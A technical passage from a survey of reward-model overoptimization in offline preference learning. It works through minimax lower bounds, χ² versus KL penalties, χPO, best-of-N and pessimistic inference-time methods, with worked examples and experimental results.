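The proof uses a reward model that gives every response the same score, so it offers the learner no guidance. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that the algorithm returns. For any comparator $\pi^*$, the proof sets the true reward above the score for responses that $\pi^*$ gives more often than $\hat\pi$, and below it for responses that $\hat\pi$ gives more often. The adjustments are largest where the reference policy's probability is low. They produce a regret of exactly

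$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\sum_y \frac{(\pi^*(y) - \hat\pi(y))^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}}.$$

The rest of the proof depends on how far the algorithm has moved from the reference policy. If the coefficient of $\hat\pi$ is above $C^*/8$, the comparator is the reference policy. The formula then gives $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi} - 1}$, so the algorithm has made the policy worse than the reference policy it started from. If the coefficient is $C^*/8$ or lower, the comparator is a mixture of the reference policy and the most poorly covered policy, and the algorithm misses the mixture's extra reward.

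This bound is only guaranteed to hold for some reward model with error $\varepsilon^2$, and the one in the proof contains no information about which responses are better. The proof also lets the true reward take any real value, although the paper's framework otherwise confines it to a fixed range. Within a fixed range, regret cannot keep growing as coverage gets worse, just as it stops at 1/4 in the two-world example. The bound is otherwise tight up to a constant, since the same paper gives an algorithm that matches it.

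### Learning from comparisons

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* gives a lower bound for preference data, which contain comparisons instead of rewards (Theorem 2.2). The learner receives $n$ pairs of responses from a base policy, and the choices between them follow the Bradley–Terry model. Earlier bounds cited in the paper showed that a learner may need roughly as many samples as the coverage coefficient to see the best response even once. The new bound also describes how slowly the error shrinks after that.

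In the proof, the base policy gives one response with probability $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is small, and $d$ other responses share the remaining $\eta$ equally. The learner has to find the target policy, the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective with the true reward. All candidate targets give the $d+1$ responses almost equal probabilities. They differ in which half of the rare responses has slightly higher rewards.

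A comparison can help to identify the target only if it contains a rare response, which seldom happens. By the theorem, every method has an expected KL divergence between the target and the learned policy of at least a constant times

$$\min\left(\frac{C}{n},\ \frac1{d^2}\right)$$

for some target. The coverage coefficient $C$ is here a worst case over policies within a certain distance of the target, and it is roughly $d/\eta$. If ten rare responses share a probability of 0.001, $C$ is about 10,000. When the comparisons come from a different model's responses, that model's coverage determines the bound.

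The theorem bounds the distance to a target policy, not regret. According to the paper, its results can be converted into regret on the penalized objective, but this regret is different from a shortfall in true reward.

### Preferences without a reward

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response has a single reward. People's preferences may not fit this assumption, since they might prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. In their section on general preferences, Huang, Zhan and colleagues therefore drop the reward and look for a minimax winner, a policy whose win rate against its strongest challenger is as high as possible.

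Here even good coverage of the best policy is not enough. Their Theorem 7.1 gives two problems in which the data cover a minimax winner with a largest probability ratio of at most 2, and the learner knows that one of two preference models is correct. Still, any algorithm has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 in at least one of the problems, however many comparisons it gets. The gap measures how badly a policy does against its strongest challengers, and 1/8 means that some challenger beats the learned policy about 53% of the time on average.

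An example with three responses, D, E and F, shows how unlimited data can fail to help. The reference policy gives D and E half the time each and never gives F, and people are evenly split between D and E. In one world, F always beats E but loses to D 75% of the time. In the other, F always beats D but loses to E 75% of the time. D is a minimax winner in the first world and E in the second, and the data cover each with a coefficient of 2. But no comparison in the data involves F, so the data have the same distribution in both worlds.

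The learner gets the best worst case by giving all three responses equally often. Even then, some challenger beats this policy 58% of the time in each world. The Bradley–Terry model rules out both worlds. People are evenly split between D and E, so under the model both have the same reward, and F has the same chance of beating each. Assuming a single reward therefore lets the learner draw conclusions about comparisons that aren't in the data.

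### What the proofs assume about rewards

Each bound depends on what the learner knows in advance as well as on coverage. The next table sets out the assumptions.

| Result | What can differ between worlds | What the learner can use |
|---|---|---|
| Rashidinejad and colleagues | The average reward of each response, anywhere from 0 to 1 | Any rule for choosing a response from $N$ noisy rewards |
| Huang, Block and colleagues | Any true reward within mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ of the reward model | The reference policy's probabilities, the reward model and unlimited computation |
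| *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* | Bradley–Terry rewards with a separate parameter for each response | Any estimate from $n$ comparisons, and the knowledge that the target is nearly uniform |
| Huang, Zhan and colleagues | Which of two known preference models is correct | Any algorithm and any number of comparisons |

The three bounds that involve rewards allow the rewards of different responses to be unrelated, so a learner can know the rewards of common responses accurately and still know nothing about the reward of a rare one. This is true even of the bound for comparisons, whose general framework calculates rewards from features that responses can share, because the proof gives each response its own feature.

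More information about the rewards can weaken a bound considerably. Suppose the learner in the two-world example is given that the two responses differ in reward by at most 0.05. Then $\Delta$ is at most 0.05, and the coin toss has regret at most 0.025, even though coverage is as poor as before. Whether real reward models incorporate useful information of this kind depends on how they generalize, which coverage alone does not determine.

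The bounds apply however cautious the learner is. It can randomize, stay near the reference policy or return it unchanged, but it cannot ask for new judgements.

### Forced regret without forced decline

An offline algorithm can stay near the reference policy, which matters for the claim that overoptimization is unavoidable. For the two-world example with $p = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$, the table below compares four policies by their regret and by how much their true reward differs from the reference policy's.

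| Probability of the rare response | Regret, good world | Regret, bad world | Change from reference, good world | Change from reference, bad world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3162 | 0 | −0.0003 | +0.0003 |
| 0.001 (reference policy) | 0.3159 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1581 | 0.1581 | +0.1578 | −0.1578 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3162 | +0.3159 | −0.3159 |

A learner that never gives the rare response has a regret of 0.3162 in the good world, twice the minimum that the bound requires. But it is at most 0.0003 worse than the reference policy in either world, and only because the reference policy sometimes gives the rare response, which is better in the good world. A learner that returns the reference policy avoids this loss. Its regret is large because it fails to find a better policy, but its true reward never falls.

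The lower bounds prove that no offline algorithm can guarantee low regret against poorly covered policies, but they do not prove that optimization must eventually lower the true reward. Proving that would require ruling out every algorithm that keeps the reference policy's quality, which is impossible because an algorithm can always return the reference policy.

The bounds do link the risk of decline to regret. The coin toss has the lowest worst-case regret in the table, and it is 0.1578 worse than the reference policy in the bad world. For any probability of the rare response between 0.001 and 0.5, worst-case regret and worst-case decline add up to 0.3159, so a learner can reduce one only by increasing the other. This is a serious restriction for a developer who wants large improvements from rare responses, but the developer can still choose how much decline to risk.

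The proof for comparisons shows even more clearly that a learner can have regret without lowering the true reward. Its target policies are nearly uniform although the base policy almost always gives one response, which is possible only if the rare responses have much higher true rewards. If ten rare responses have a combined probability of 0.001 under the base policy, the common response's reward is about 9.2 below their average. A learner that ignored the data and gave all eleven responses equally often would raise the average true reward by about 8.4, and the lower bound on its distance from the target would still hold.

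The same is true in the example with D, E and F, if we measure improvement by how often people prefer the new policy's answers to the reference policy's. The policy that gives all three equally often can still be beaten by some challenger, but it beats the reference policy about 54% of the time in both worlds.

The two-world example and the proof of Proposition 2.3 both use a reward model that cannot distinguish between responses. With a more informative model, some policies must improve. The calculation behind Proposition 2.3 also gives a guarantee for any policy $\pi$. If $\hat J(\pi)$ is its average predicted reward, then

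$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi - 1}.$$

In the earlier example, a prompt has an ordinary response A, a good response B and a bad response C that the reward model overrates. The mean squared error there is 0.00121. Always answering B has a predicted gain of 0.494 over the reference policy, of which at most 0.346 can be due to this error. The true gain is therefore at least 0.148, whichever responses the reward model has misjudged. Always answering C has a larger predicted gain, 0.594, but the error in that prediction could be as large as 1.10, so the inequality doesn't guarantee that this policy is an improvement.

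## The reply that cautious optimization prevents the decline

An offline learner can avoid a decline by returning the reference policy, but then the model doesn't improve. A pessimistic learner looks for improvements while limiting the risk. It reduces each policy's predicted reward by an allowance for how wrong the prediction could be, then chooses the policy with the highest remaining value. Huang, Zhan and colleagues lean towards an algorithmic explanation of overoptimization because pessimism already has strong guarantees in offline reinforcement learning, and standard methods for training language models make poor use of it. They argue that a KL penalty is too weak to make a learner pessimistic and that a χ² penalty is strong enough.

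### How far a reward model can misjudge a policy

The allowance has to cover the difference between a policy's average predicted reward $\hat J(\pi)$ and its true value $J(\pi)$. We can bound this difference using only the coverage coefficient and the reward model's mean squared error:

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|\hat r - r^*|\right] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^2\right]}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon^2} \;=\; \sqrt{C^\pi \varepsilon^2}.$$

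The first step rewrites an average over the policy's responses as a weighted average over the reference policy's responses. The second step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the product of the two root mean squares. The last step holds because the average of the squared ratio over the reference policy equals the average of the ratio over $\pi$, which is $C^\pi$.

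The next table applies this allowance to the prompt with an ordinary response A, a good response B and a bad response C that the reward model overrates.

| Policy | Predicted reward | Coverage coefficient | Allowance | Remaining value | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| Always B | 1.00 | 100 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Always C | 1.10 | 1,000 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |

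C has the highest predicted reward, but B has the highest value after the deduction. The deduction depends only on how rarely the data contain C and how large the average error is, so the learner can apply it without detecting that the reward model is wrong about C.

A similar rule can prevent any decline. By the inequality at the end of the previous section, a policy's true gain over the reference policy is at least its predicted gain minus $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi - 1}$. This lower bound is zero for the reference policy, so a learner that picks the policy with the largest lower bound can't do worse than the reference policy. This holds for any errors with mean square $\varepsilon^2$, provided the learner knows $\varepsilon$ or an upper bound on it. Optimizing a learned reward therefore doesn't have to make a policy worse, even when coverage is poor.

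### Why a χ² penalty measures uncertainty

The χ² divergence is a rescaled coverage coefficient:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1\Big)^2\right] = \frac{C^\pi - 1}{2}.$$

A penalty on this divergence is therefore a penalty on the quantity that determines how wrong the reward model can be. The allowance grows with the square root of $C^\pi$, whereas the penalty grows in proportion to it, but a standard inequality connects the two. For any $\beta > 0$,

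$$\sqrt{C^\pi\varepsilon^2} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,C^\pi + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

So predicted reward minus $\beta D_{\chi^2}$ is, apart from a constant, a lower bound on true reward. Suppose that $\hat\pi$ maximizes it. Using the bound once for $\hat\pi$ and once for a comparator $\pi^*$ gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,C^{\pi^*} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

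The bound does not depend on the coverage of $\hat\pi$, because the penalty accounts for it. Without the penalty, the bound would have to include the coverage coefficient of whichever policy the optimizer chose, which could be very large.

The second term accounts for the regret from too much caution, and the third for the regret from too little. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$ balances them and gives a regret of at most $2\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2}$. This is within a factor of eight of the minimum worst-case regret in Proposition 2.3, so no offline method can do much better in the worst case. The same argument shows that $\hat\pi$ can fall below the reference policy by at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$. In the example, this bound is 0.03 when $\beta = 0.02$, but it grows as $\beta$ shrinks.

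### χPO and its guarantee

To apply this without a separate reward model, Huang, Zhan and colleagues modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as a response's reward. Their algorithm, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), replaces the logarithm of the ratio $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with $z + \log z$ and clips the difference between the two rewards in each comparison. The added $z$ corresponds to a χ² penalty, and the logarithm corresponds to a KL penalty. They keep the KL penalty so that every response the reference policy can give still has some probability under the trained policy, which lets them recover rewards from that policy.

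Their Theorem 3.1 covers $n$ comparisons between the reference policy's responses. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the trained policy satisfies, for every comparator at once and up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \beta\, C^{\pi^*} + \frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{V^2 e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $R$ is the range of the true rewards, $V$ bounds the differences between the rewards implied by candidate policies, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates. The terms have the same roles as in the simpler bound, with statistical error in place of $\varepsilon^2$. If $\beta$ is chosen to suit the comparator, the first term alone gives the regret bound. The number of comparisons needed to reach a fixed target regret then grows in proportion to $C^{\pi^*}$.

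The theorem guarantees that χPO's policy will be at most slightly worse than any well-covered comparator policy. This includes the reference policy it starts from, which has a coefficient of 1. DPO has no such guarantee, because the amount of data it needs can depend on the worst-covered candidate even when the comparator is well covered.

The theorem assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the candidates include the best policy for the penalized objective with the true reward. The factor $e^{2R}$ can also be large, about 400 for $R = 3$. It arises because, under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a much higher reward wins nearly every comparison, so it is hard to tell from the choices exactly how large the difference in reward is.

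For preferences that do not fit a single reward, Huang, Zhan and colleagues offer an iterative version of χPO. Its guarantee is useful when, for each policy, the data cover another policy that does nearly as well against it as the strongest challenger. This condition is stronger than coverage of the winning policy alone, which their impossibility result showed is not enough.

### Why KL is weaker

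Both penalties discourage large probability ratios, but they allow very different amounts of movement. If predicted rewards lie between 0 and $R$, a KL-penalized policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to $e^{R/\beta}$. With a χ² penalty, the solution is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda(x)}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The largest possible factor is then $1 + R/\beta$, and the mixed penalty in χPO has the same limit up to a constant. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the χ² limit is 21, while the KL limit is about 485 million.

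The three-response example shows the effect on true reward.

| Penalty | β | Probability of B | Probability of C | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.51 |
| KL | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| KL | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| KL | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| χ² | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.007 | 0.53 |
| χ² | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| χ² | 0.002 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| χ² | 0.0002 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

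The same $\beta$ has different effects under the two penalties, so comparing the best result of each is fairer. KL reaches a true reward of about 0.71 at best, and χ² reaches about 0.89. χ² also leaves more room for error in setting $\beta$. Halving the best $\beta$ under KL pushes the policy's true reward below its starting value of 0.5045, while under χ² a developer would have to divide the best $\beta$ by about 25 for that to happen.

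A χ² penalty prevents the decline here only if $\beta$ is large enough. When $\beta$ is too small, the policy again gives mostly C, as the last row shows. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits the decline to $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.0002$ that limit is about 3, which allows any outcome.

### Do the failures of KL need unbounded rewards?

In the earlier examples of the KL failure that Fluri and colleagues proved, the reward model had to predict a reward of at least 2.21 for C, more than twice the highest true reward. A developer could therefore object that a sensible reward model would never predict a reward that high.

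Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) make this objection precise in *The Importance of Online Data*. They assume that every predicted reward lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, since developers routinely clip or normalize rewards during training. The trained policy must do at least as well as the reference policy on the penalized objective, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most the largest possible gain in predicted reward, $2R'$, divided by $\beta$. Their own counterexample for RLHF would need a predicted reward that tends to infinity, which they consider unrealistic.

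Clipping does remove the extreme cases. If predicted rewards are clipped to between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.2$, the KL-penalized policy can multiply a response's probability by at most $e^5 \approx 148$. If the reference policy gives a response once in a million attempts, its probability then stays below 0.02%, however large the reward model's error.

But the limit on KL divergence is weak. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ it equals 20, which permits a policy that always gives a response with reference probability $e^{-20}$, about two in a billion. Song and colleagues prove that regret on the KL-penalized objective is at most a constant times the reward model's root mean squared error, multiplied by the largest probability ratio of any policy within the KL limit. But they note that this ratio can be exponentially large. For a language model with a reward range of 5 and $\beta = 0.05$, the factor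 $e^{R/\beta}$ is about $10^{43}$, and long responses can easily be rare enough under the reference policy for a factor that large to matter.

KL can also fail when all rewards, true and predicted, lie between 0 and 1. Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct a prompt with a safe response that has a reward of 1/2 and makes up half of the data. Two rare responses each have probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. One has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the learner doesn't know which is which. Every other response has a reward of 0. In at least 6% of data sets, neither rare response appears, and the learner may then adopt a reward model that swaps their rewards.

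With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the KL-penalized policy gives the worthless rare response about 96% of the time, and true reward falls from 0.25 to 0.02. With a χ² penalty and $\beta = 1/\sqrt n \approx 0.03$, the policy gives the safe response about 99% of the time, for a true reward of 0.496. Neither policy can reliably find the better rare response, because the data contain no information about it, but the χ² policy gets nearly all the value of the safe response.

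Raising $\beta$ to about 0.14 would make the KL policy give the safe response to this prompt 94% of the time. The full proof therefore adds a second prompt, on which the safe response is only about 0.05 better than the others when $n = 1{,}000$. Any $\beta$ large enough to make the policy reliably give the safe response on the first prompt is too large to exploit this small difference, so on the second prompt the policy gives the better response at most two-thirds of the time. For every $\beta$, KL then falls short of the safe response by at least 1/16 or by at least $\log 2/(16\log n)$. Halving the second amount requires squaring the number of comparisons, while halving χPO's bound, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, requires only four times as many. The result supports a conjecture by Song and colleagues that KL is too weak to give a useful guarantee when the data cover only the comparator.

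### Adding imitation to DPO

DPO+SFT, another cautious method, which several groups proposed in 2024, fails on the same construction. It adds a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO objective that rewards the policy for keeping a high probability on the reference policy's responses. The term looks like a simple way to prevent drift, and it comes from the pessimistic idea of choosing the policy that does best against the least favourable reward function that still fits the data.

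That problem is hard to solve for a language model, so the derivation reverses the order. It first finds the least favourable reward function, assuming that a policy will be optimized for it, and then optimizes the policy. The two orders are equivalent if the set of possible reward functions is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set, but sets of neural networks are generally not convex.

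In the construction, the set contains two reward functions, which disagree about which rare response is good. When the data include neither response, both functions fit equally well, and the imitation term doesn't distinguish between their policies either. DPO+SFT can therefore return the policy for the wrong function. The original order would have avoided this, because only the safe response has a decent reward under both functions. Averaging would also have helped, because each rare response would then score 1/2, the same as the safe one, so optimizing the average wouldn't favor the rare responses. So a penalty for leaving the reference policy isn't necessarily pessimistic, even if it was derived from a pessimistic objective.

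### Best-of-N and a cautious alternative

Best-of-N has no separate penalty. Raising the number of samples N makes a good response more likely to appear, but also a badly overrated one. In the three-response example, best-of-N returns C whenever C is among the N samples, and otherwise returns B if B is among them. True reward rises from 0.50 at N = 1 to 0.77 at N = 170, then falls to 0.37 at N = 1,000 and to practically zero at N = 10,000.

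Huang, Block and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough N, the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

$$\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term falls as N grows and the second rises. Theorem 3.2 gives problems on which regret does grow like $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, up to logarithmic factors, even though the comparator is well covered. Even the best N can leave a regret of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while order $\varepsilon$ is possible in principle. If $\varepsilon = 0.001$, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

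Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, also draws N responses and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It uses the predicted rewards to estimate the threshold $\lambda$ in the formula for the χ²-penalized policy. It then goes through the responses, accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold, and returns the first one accepted. An excellent score therefore gives a response only a limited advantage, and a rare response with such a score remains fairly unlikely to be returned. As N grows, the output approaches the χ²-penalized policy instead of the top-scoring response.

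With a suitable $\beta$, this method matches the lower bound up to a constant (Theorem 4.1). It needs roughly $R/\beta$ samples, whereas imitating a KL-penalized policy in the same way can take $e^{R/\beta}$. If its performance starts above the guaranteed level, it can still fall as N grows, but not below that level.

Huang, Block and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with four language models and four reward models. Best-of-N used 8,192 samples. The next table shows the percentage change from each language model's own accuracy, for the smallest and largest reward models.

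| Language model | Smallest: best-of-N | Smallest: pessimism | Largest: best-of-N | Largest: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-N made all four language models worse than they were without optimization, and pessimism avoided this. Pessimism's gains for the two Phi models were smaller than their standard errors, so it did little more than preserve those models' original accuracy. With the largest reward model, best-of-N did better than pessimism for all four models, most clearly for Mistral-7B. The two methods performed nearly equally with the second-largest reward model.

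The comparison somewhat favours pessimism, because the researchers chose the best $\beta$ for it but kept N fixed for best-of-N. They report that the two methods perform similarly when N is well chosen, and they attribute this to the tasks having answers that are either right or wrong. The best policy's average and largest probability ratios are then equal, so best-of-N also has a near-optimal guarantee.

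### Summarization experiments

Huang, Zhan and colleagues compared χPO with DPO by training a language model with about a billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. For each of 512 prompts, GPT-4o judged whether the model's summary was better than the one in the data set. The table gives the average win rate over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
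|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting ($\beta = 0.05$, one epoch), the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. When the penalty is ten times weaker, DPO collapses, while χPO still wins about half of its comparisons. But χPO's win rate also fell at $\beta = 0.05$, from 56.5% to 48.0%, when training continued for four epochs. The theorem allows this because it limits how much worse the final policy can be than a covered comparator, but does not guarantee steady improvement during training.

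The researchers also tuned two parameters in χPO that DPO doesn't have. In five of the six settings, they used a penalty stronger than KL but weaker than χ², because very large probability ratios can make training unstable. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a penalty stronger than KL helps, but weaker evidence for the exact form of χPO.

Song and colleagues improved DPO in a different way. DPO applies its KL penalty only through responses in the data set, so the policy can drift towards responses that never appear there. They prove that the KL divergence can therefore be infinite when the reference policy never gives some responses, even if the rewards DPO implies are accurate on the data. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), measures the divergence on fresh responses from the current policy, without collecting new judgements. On the same summarization task, with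 a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. This suggests that DPO's problems are due partly to how it applies the penalty, not only to the choice of KL.

### Rewards that are wrong for other reasons

A reward model can also be wrong because its designers chose an imperfect measure. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic controller that should minimize commuting time but is rewarded for average vehicle speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so speed seems a reasonable proxy. They point out that the problem is a misspecified reward, not a lack of data, and more samples of ordinary driving would not correct it.

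Their theory starts from the correlation $\rho$ between the proxy and the true reward under a base policy, and it shows that a χ² penalty can guarantee an improvement over that policy. In a one-step task, we can see how by splitting the standardized proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder with variance $1 - \rho^2$. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the remainder gives

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_*} \;\ge\; \frac1\rho\left[\frac{\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(C^\pi - 1)}\right],$$

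where $\sigma_*$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the true and predicted rewards under the reference policy. The higher the correlation, the less caution is necessary. In the three-response example $\rho$ is 0.78, and the formula guarantees that always answering B improves true reward by at least 0.2. The mean squared error guaranteed only 0.148. Correlation also ignores any constant error in the reward level, which comparisons could not reveal anyway.

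For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the states and actions a policy reaches, because a small change in one action can lead to very different situations later. When a language model's whole response counts as one step, this is the same as a χ² penalty on responses. They tested this in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in RLHF. In all four, penalizing the states and actions reached gave higher true reward than penalizing differences in action probabilities. The χ² penalty was generally less sensitive to its strength than the KL penalty, and often gave higher true reward.

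### When the objective includes the penalty

For some penalties, poor coverage stops mattering if we redefine success as coming close to the best policy on true reward minus the penalty. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition with f-divergence penalties. Each f-divergence, including KL and χ², is defined by a convex function $f$ of the probability ratio. The function for χ² is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive level, but the function for KL is not.

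With a KL penalty, a learner needs a number of samples proportional to $1/(\beta\tau)$ times a coverage coefficient to come within $\tau$ of the best combined value, and a lower bound in the paper shows that some such factor is unavoidable. With a strongly convex $f$, the coverage factor disappears. The learner also doesn't need an explicit allowance for uncertainty because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, the penalty already keeps the policy close enough to the reference.

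This does not contradict the minimax lower bounds, because the comparator has changed. In the three-response example with a χ² penalty weighted by $\beta = 0.1$, always answering B has a true reward of 1 and a penalty of 4.95, so its combined value is −3.95. The best policy on the combined objective has a true reward of only 0.53. The policy trained on the faulty reward model comes within 0.005 of the best combined value, but its regret against always answering B is still 0.47.

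Poor coverage matters again when a developer wants low regret in true reward. The penalty on a comparator is $\beta(C^{\pi^*} - 1)/2$, so reducing it to about $\tau$ requires setting $\beta$ near $2\tau/C^{\pi^*}$. Substituting this into the sample requirement gives roughly $C^{\pi^*}/\tau^2$ samples, the same dependence on coverage as in χPO's guarantee. The result of Zhao and colleagues is useful to a developer who values staying close to the reference policy for its own sake, but a developer who uses the penalty only as protection against errors still needs coverage.

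### What caution costs

A pessimistic learner rejects good responses that are rare in the data, even when the reward model scores them correctly. Suppose B were as rare as C, with a probability of 0.001. Its allowance would rise to 1.1, and its remaining value would be −0.1, below the 0.47 for A. The learner would choose A and lose half of the available reward. With this reward model's error, B must make up more than about 0.4% of the reference policy's responses before the learner chooses it over A. The lower bounds imply that some loss of this kind is unavoidable, since a learner that accepted every rare response with a high score would sometimes accept C.

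The other drawback is that nobody knows exactly how cautious to be. The best $\beta$ depends on the reward model's error and on how well the data cover a good comparator. Huang, Zhan and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose $\beta$ from data, because the best choice depends on the unknown true values of policies. If the developer sets $\beta$ without this knowledge, the paper's guarantee still holds for all comparators, but the regret bound grows in proportion to $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root. For a comparator with a coefficient of 100, the bound is ten times larger.

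A developer can try several values of $\beta$ and test the resulting policies, as the researchers did. But their tests used correct answers or a separate judge, which provided information about the optimized policies' responses that the original comparisons did not contain. If the developer checks the policies only with the reward model, the least cautious setting will score highest, because weakening the penalty never lowers the predicted reward.

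## The reply that reward models generalize beyond their data

A pessimistic learner penalizes any response that the reference policy rarely gives, even one that differs from a common response by a single comma. The coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ depends only on probabilities, so it ignores similarities between responses. But a reward model scores all responses with the same parameters, so training it on comparisons between common responses also changes its scores for rare ones. If the model learns the right pattern, it can score rare responses accurately even when $C^\pi$ is very large.

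*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) shows what can go wrong without this sharing, using an example with three possible responses and policies that have a separate parameter for each. The best response makes up more than half of the data, but a bad one appears once and wins its comparison by chance. With a probability of at least 10%, DPO then falls short of the best available policy by more than 0.15 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. χPO's guarantee requires data from the reference policy, which these are not, so χPO can fail in the same way when its penalty is weak. If the bad response shared features with others in the data, comparisons involving those responses could outweigh the one misleading judgement.

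### Coverage relative to a reward class

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a coefficient that takes shared parameters into account. It depends on the reward class $\mathcal R$, the set of reward functions that the learner considers possible. Let $e_r = r^* - r$ be the error of a function $r$ in the class. If the reference policy supplies both responses in every comparison, the coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is

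$$C_{\mathcal R}(\pi) = \sup_{r \in \mathcal R}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\ y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e_r(x,y) - e_r(x,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(e_r(x,y) - e_r(x,y'))^2\big]}},$$

or zero if this is negative. The numerator is the function's error about the policy's advantage over the reference policy, and the denominator is its typical error about pairs in the data. The coefficient is therefore large only if some function in the class fits the data well but misjudges the policy.

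If the class contains every possible function, $C_{\mathcal R}(\pi)^2$ equals $(C^\pi - 1)/2$, about half the ordinary coverage coefficient. Using a smaller class cannot raise $C_{\mathcal R}(\pi)$ and sometimes lowers it a great deal.

Zhan and colleagues' algorithm, FREEHAND, keeps every reward function that explains the comparisons almost as well as the best one does. It then chooses the policy with the largest advantage over the reference policy under the least favourable of these functions. If the class contains the true reward, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret against any comparator $\pi^*$ is at most a constant times

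$$\kappa\, C_{\mathcal R}(\pi^*)\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, and $\log\mathcal N$ measures the size of the class and is roughly $d$ for a weighted sum of $d$ features. The factor $\kappa$ plays the same role as $e^{2R}$ in χPO's guarantee and is about 22 if true rewards span a range of 3.

With high probability, FREEHAND also avoids a decline, because returning the reference policy would already guarantee an advantage of zero. But finding the policy that FREEHAND returns is computationally hard in general, so practical versions have to approximate it.

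Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study the case where the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. For a language model, the features $\phi$ could be the output of the pretrained network without its last layer. They measure coverage with the matrix

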